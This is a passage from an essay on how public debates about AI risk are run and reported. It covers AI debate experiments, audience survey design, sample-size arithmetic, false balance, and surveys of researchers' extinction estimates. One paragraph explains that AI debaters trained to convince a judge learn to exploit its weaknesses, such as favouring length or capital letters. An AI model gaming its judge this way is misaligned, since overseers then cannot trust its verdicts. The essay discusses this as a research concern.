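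Irving's published work gives some support to the more hopeful view. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate cover every strategy available to the dishonest prover, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas tests on today's models can't show how a much more capable system would behave. The guarantees still depend on a reliable human judge and on training that finds the strategies the theory describes.

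### How AI debate differs from public debate

These experiments differ from a public debate on AI risk in several ways that affect accuracy:

| | AI debate experiments | Public debate on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The researchers know it | Nobody knows it |
| Evidence | In the reading experiments, quotations from a fixed text | Claims that listeners can rarely check from their seats |
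| Debaters | Often two copies of one model | People with different skills, knowledge and reputations |
| Incentives | In training, rewards over many rounds | Winning a vote, protecting a reputation, serving a cause |
| Test of the judge | Whether the verdict is right | None |

Accuracy can be measured only on questions with known answers, which people have already settled some other way. The 88% accuracy of Khan's human judges therefore doesn't carry over to AI risk. Those judges chose between answers about a passage, and a debater could prove a point by quoting it. Speakers at the Munk Debate had no such text to quote. The closest equivalent in AI risk is a dispute about a published safety test, where one side can point to a line in a transcript.

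Using two copies of the same model removes the risk that a better speaker wins with the worse case. But a simple falsehood can still be easier to argue than a complicated truth, and both copies may share a mistake that neither will point out. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun weren't evenly matched, as two copies would be, but they had reached their views separately.

Training rewards AI debaters for convincing the judge, and this incentive is much stronger than any a human speaker has. It favours honesty if the judge tends to be right, but if length or capital letters impress the judge, the debaters will learn to use them. Over thousands of rounds, they will find weaknesses in the judge that a human speaker would never discover in a single evening.

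Several findings about human audiences also seem to apply to AI debate. The AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments was too easily swayed by long critiques, much as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were by long lists of factual claims. In both cases, limiting length removed much of the advantage, but with the same drawback as a time limit on stage.

Carro and colleagues found in earlier work that AI judges could favour whoever spoke second, so they had both debaters write at the same time in each round. Having the last word may also have helped the sceptical side in the AI Impacts survey. The earlier work also found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which fits Schwardmann and colleagues' results for human debaters.

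The scoring rule that makes popular positions lose Oxford-style debates matters less for AI debate, because researchers score each verdict against the right answer instead of counting which side gained support. The rule can still distort before-and-after comparisons, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Strategic voting and audience members who leave early have no obvious equivalent in AI debate. It also doesn't matter if a debate's effect fades within months, because training uses the verdict immediately.

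A judge in an experiment can find out the next day that she was wrong, and researchers can change the rules if too many judges make the same mistake. People who listen to a public debate on AI risk don't get this feedback. For example, those who left the 2023 Munk Debate more or less worried about extinction still haven't found out whether they were right.

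## How should debates about AI risk be run and reported?

Organisers of a public debate on AI risk could learn far more than they would from two votes on a motion, mostly by asking listeners better questions and asking them more than twice. They still couldn't tell listeners who was right.

### A better design

A debate motion should name an event and a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Organizers could replace "AI poses an existential threat" with "There is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100", and could ask listeners to estimate the probability themselves instead of voting.

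It would help to ask each listener for two probabilities, one assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded and one assuming strict regulation. Kestin and Soares asked for the first at Harvard. The difference between the two answers would show how avoidable the listener thinks the danger is.

| Feature | Distortion it removes |
|---|---|
| A motion with a defined event and date | Listeners answer different questions, or reinterpret the motion halfway through |
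| Probabilities instead of for or against | Large changes of belief leave the vote unchanged, and tiny ones near a threshold swing it |
| Answers matched person by person | People who leave early or answer only once change the totals |
| A comparison group | The debate gets credit for changes that would have happened anyway |
| A factual quiz | Organisers mistake confidence for knowledge |
| Near-term questions, scored later | Organisers mistake persuasion for accuracy |
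| A follow-up some weeks later | A reaction that soon fades looks like a lasting change |

Organisers can match each listener's answers with just a number on the ticket, which the listener enters each time. For a comparison group, organisers of a popular event could allot tickets by lottery and send the same questions to the people who missed out, who wanted to come just as much as those who got in. Comparing the two groups' answers would show the effect of the whole evening, but finding how much of it came from the arguments would require a third group that heard a neutral lecture.

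Both sides should approve the quiz, because the choice of facts can favour one of them. But *Why They Disagree*, which analysed hundreds of expert conversations about AI risk, found that the opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts, so a quiz on those facts alone would miss most of the dispute. Organisers could also ask listeners what the speakers think, for example which of the two sceptics at the Munk Debate expected very powerful AI. That question has a right answer, and a listener who gets it wrong hasn't followed the argument.

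A large audience doesn't make up for having few near-term questions, because a thousand forecasts of one event can be scored against only one outcome. Few listeners would want to answer 50 questions at a live debate, but organisers could give each listener a few questions chosen at random from a long list. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a similar method in the group's surveys of researchers, where most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents.

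Organisers should also copy a question from a national poll, to show how unusual their audience is. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In comparison, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The event is therefore a poor guide to how the same talk would affect a typical group of Harvard undergraduates.

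None of this stops people from lying in the first survey to help their side. The simplest remedy is not to declare a winner.

### How many listeners does it take?

With two camps, each matched voter scores +1 for moving to the motion's side, −1 for leaving it and 0 for staying put. The swing, δ, is the average score. If a share d of the audience switches and the swing is small, the variance of the scores is close to d, so the standard error of the swing among n voters is about √(d/n).

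Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For that, the swing must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2.8² × d/δ² = 7.84 × d/δ²

A three-point swing with 10% of the audience switching therefore takes 7.84 × 0.1/0.03², or about 870 matched voters.

| Share of the audience that switches | Voters needed for a 3-point swing | Voters needed for a 6-point swing |
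|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 220 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 440 |

A comparison group makes a change in opinion harder to detect. If its members change their answers as often as the audience does, the variance doubles, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,740 people in each group, a number few single events could reach.

Asking listeners for probabilities can also help. The same formula works for an average probability if d is replaced by the variance of people's changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting an average rise of three points takes about 200 listeners, or about 400 per group if there is a comparison group.

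At Harvard, 29 of the 89 matched people raised their estimates and six lowered them. By the formula, about 46 people would have been enough to detect a shift that lopsided. But the ten experts were far too few, since detecting a shift in which a fifth of experts lower their estimates after such an event and none raise them would take about 40.

Journalists should report how many people moved in each direction and how many answered both times. A reporter could accurately write that the median estimate at Harvard jumped 20 points without mentioning that 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answers and that the average rose by only about six points.

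### Is one against one fair?

An audience that sees one expert on each side may conclude that experts are evenly split, even when nearly all of them agree. Media critics call this kind of presentation false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that telling people how many experts hold each view doesn't fully correct the impression.

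In one of his experiments, 393 Americans saw how a panel of leading economists had answered one of four questions. On one question, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. On another, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work, and 36% disagreed. Half the participants saw only the percentages, and the rest also read a short comment from one economist on each side. When the panel mostly agreed, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think they agreed enough to guide policy. The comments made little difference when the panel was divided.

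The effects were modest. In three experiments with film reviews, people who saw only a tally of the reviews guessed that acclaimed films had scored about 89 or 90 out of 100. Those who also read the best and worst reviews guessed between 84 and 88. Koehler didn't test any scientific topics, and he measured what people thought about the experts, not about the issue. He suggests that a video of two experts debating might distort people's impressions more than written comments do. On one question, people were readier to base policy on the economists' views when the comment that agreed came first, which is a good reason to choose the first speaker by lot.

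Correcting an audience's impression of what experts believe may not change what the audience itself believes about the risk. Rode et al. (2021) describe mixed results from telling people that scientists overwhelmingly agree on climate change. Some studies found that this increased belief in global warming and support for action, and others found no such effect.

### How divided are AI researchers?

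Organisers of debates on AI risk would first have to find out the true numbers, and the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad, using four versions of the question. The median answer was 10% on one version and 5% on the other three. In mid-2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 completed surveys, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

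The results are compatible, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. Yet the headline of the team's summary, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support that answer, since it asked for only one worry. The team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, and some of those may have been about the existential threat too.

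Many headlines about the other survey also misled readers, announcing that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, when half had said 5% or more and half 5% or less. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, and complained that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

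AI Impacts has good evidence against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to respond to its survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, 95% of those who started reached the end, and the median estimate was still 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. But that last group's estimates aren't worth much, because its members had barely considered the question.

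AI Impacts also had the higher response rate, at 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey. They analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited.

Field's smaller survey of AI experts shows how much results depend on a question's wording. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible. A campaigner for either side could quote one figure and leave out the other.

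Opinion has probably moved since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatures show that many insiders share a concern, but not what proportion do, because nobody knows how many read the statement and decided not to sign.

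Whether a one-against-one debate misrepresents researchers' views depends on the motion. About half of researchers would support "There is at least a 5% chance of extinction", on the 2023 figures, so one speaker on each side would be fair. According to Field, roughly 40% of researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, so a motion set at 10% would also be reasonably balanced. The motion "AI will probably cause extinction" would not be balanced, because the average answer to one version of the question was 16.2%. At most a third of researchers could therefore have said more than 50%, and the real share was probably much smaller. Organisers who want a fair contest can set the number in the motion near the median expert estimate.

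Organisers would still have to decide whose opinion counts. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 0.38%, and so would have opposed even the 5% motion. If organisers can't decide, they could print several groups' estimates in the programme and let listeners choose whom to trust.

Others hope that experts can reduce the disagreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), about one of the largest machine-learning conferences, notes that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It argues that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on how to measure it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts would find no clear majority today, but that discussion would help them agree sooner.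 The forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 mostly kept their views, so agreeing on measurements looks more realistic than agreeing on the risk.

### Should advocates debate to win?

Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has a reason to try to win a debate about it, because votes and headlines influence politicians and her opponent will be trying to win too. Economists' work on persuasion games offers a less partisan reason, which is that debaters who want to win bring out facts their opponents would rather hide.

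That defence is weaker when speakers have little time and many true facts to choose from. An advocate who wins by leaving out inconvenient facts may also lose the audience's trust when the audience learns about them.

School debaters argue the side they are assigned, whatever they believe. Everyone knows this, so nobody takes a speaker's confidence as evidence that the side is right. *100,000+ Students Are About to Spend the Year Arguing About AI* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the 2026–27 season of the US National Speech & Debate Association, which has more than 100,000 student members. One of the autumn motions is a moratorium on building very large data centres, and the same students argue for it in one round and against it in the next. Arguing both sides may also limit the self-persuasion that Schwardmann and colleagues found in debaters who had prepared only one, though their study didn't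 test this.

Professional advocates can't credibly switch sides, but organisers could ask each of them to summarise the opponent's case until the opponent accepts the summary. Organisers could also pick the winner by how much each speaker improves listeners' forecasts on near-term questions, much as the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded people whose reasons made others' forecasts more accurate. Suppose a speaker persuades every listener to lower the probability of some event from 40% to 20%. The speaker would be credited with improving their Brier score from 0.16 to 0.04 if the event doesn't happen, or blamed for worsening it from 0.36 to 0.64 if it does. This method would reward only near-term accuracy, and organisers would have to wait a year or more and include dozens of questions to keep luck from deciding the result.

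### What should speakers talk about?

Field advises people who communicate about AI safety to begin with its basic concepts, since many of the experts he surveyed didn't know them. He also cites Vael Gates's finding, from about 100 interviews, that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophical arguments. This is sensible advice for being understood, but it doesn't imply that researchers who learn the concepts should become more worried.

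O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They want researchers and policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. This would focus debate on present harms, where people can check the claims and do something about those harms. But an unlikely danger can be the most important one if it is far worse than the rest, even when it is almost nobody's main worry. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction didn't consistently make people care less about present harms, so organisers needn't choose between the subjects. They should give each its own motion, because a debate about which danger deserves more attention can easily replace a debate about how large either one is.

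### Is a debate worth holding if nobody changes their mind?

Some people value debates on AI risk mainly because they make the subject respectable. This was a strong argument in 2023. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to one sentence partly because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The Munk Debate, held the month after the statement, showed a sold-out hall that serious scientists could disagree about extinction in public.

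The argument is weaker now. In September 2026 the main American news outlets were covering AI risk, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* appeared after one of the researcher's colleagues resigned over similar concerns. Most Americans already tell pollsters they are worried. Public debate can also make a bad argument seem respectable, as Hanson suspected when he saw unpopular positions gain support at debate after debate.

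A public event can still show people what others think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to help establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Many people may hold a view without knowing how many others share it, and organizers could show them by publishing how many audience members gave each probability. This is useful even if the debate changes none of the answers.

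The other benefit is finding cruxes. *Why They Disagree* argues that undecided people gain from seeing which facts, beliefs and values divide opponents, even if the opponents never agree. Speakers trying to win have little reason to point these out, so the moderator has to ask. Near the end, the moderator could ask each speaker what they would expect to see by 2030 if their opponent were right, and how much seeing it would change their own probability estimate. The organisers could then publish the answers alongside the audience's and invite both speakers back in 2030.
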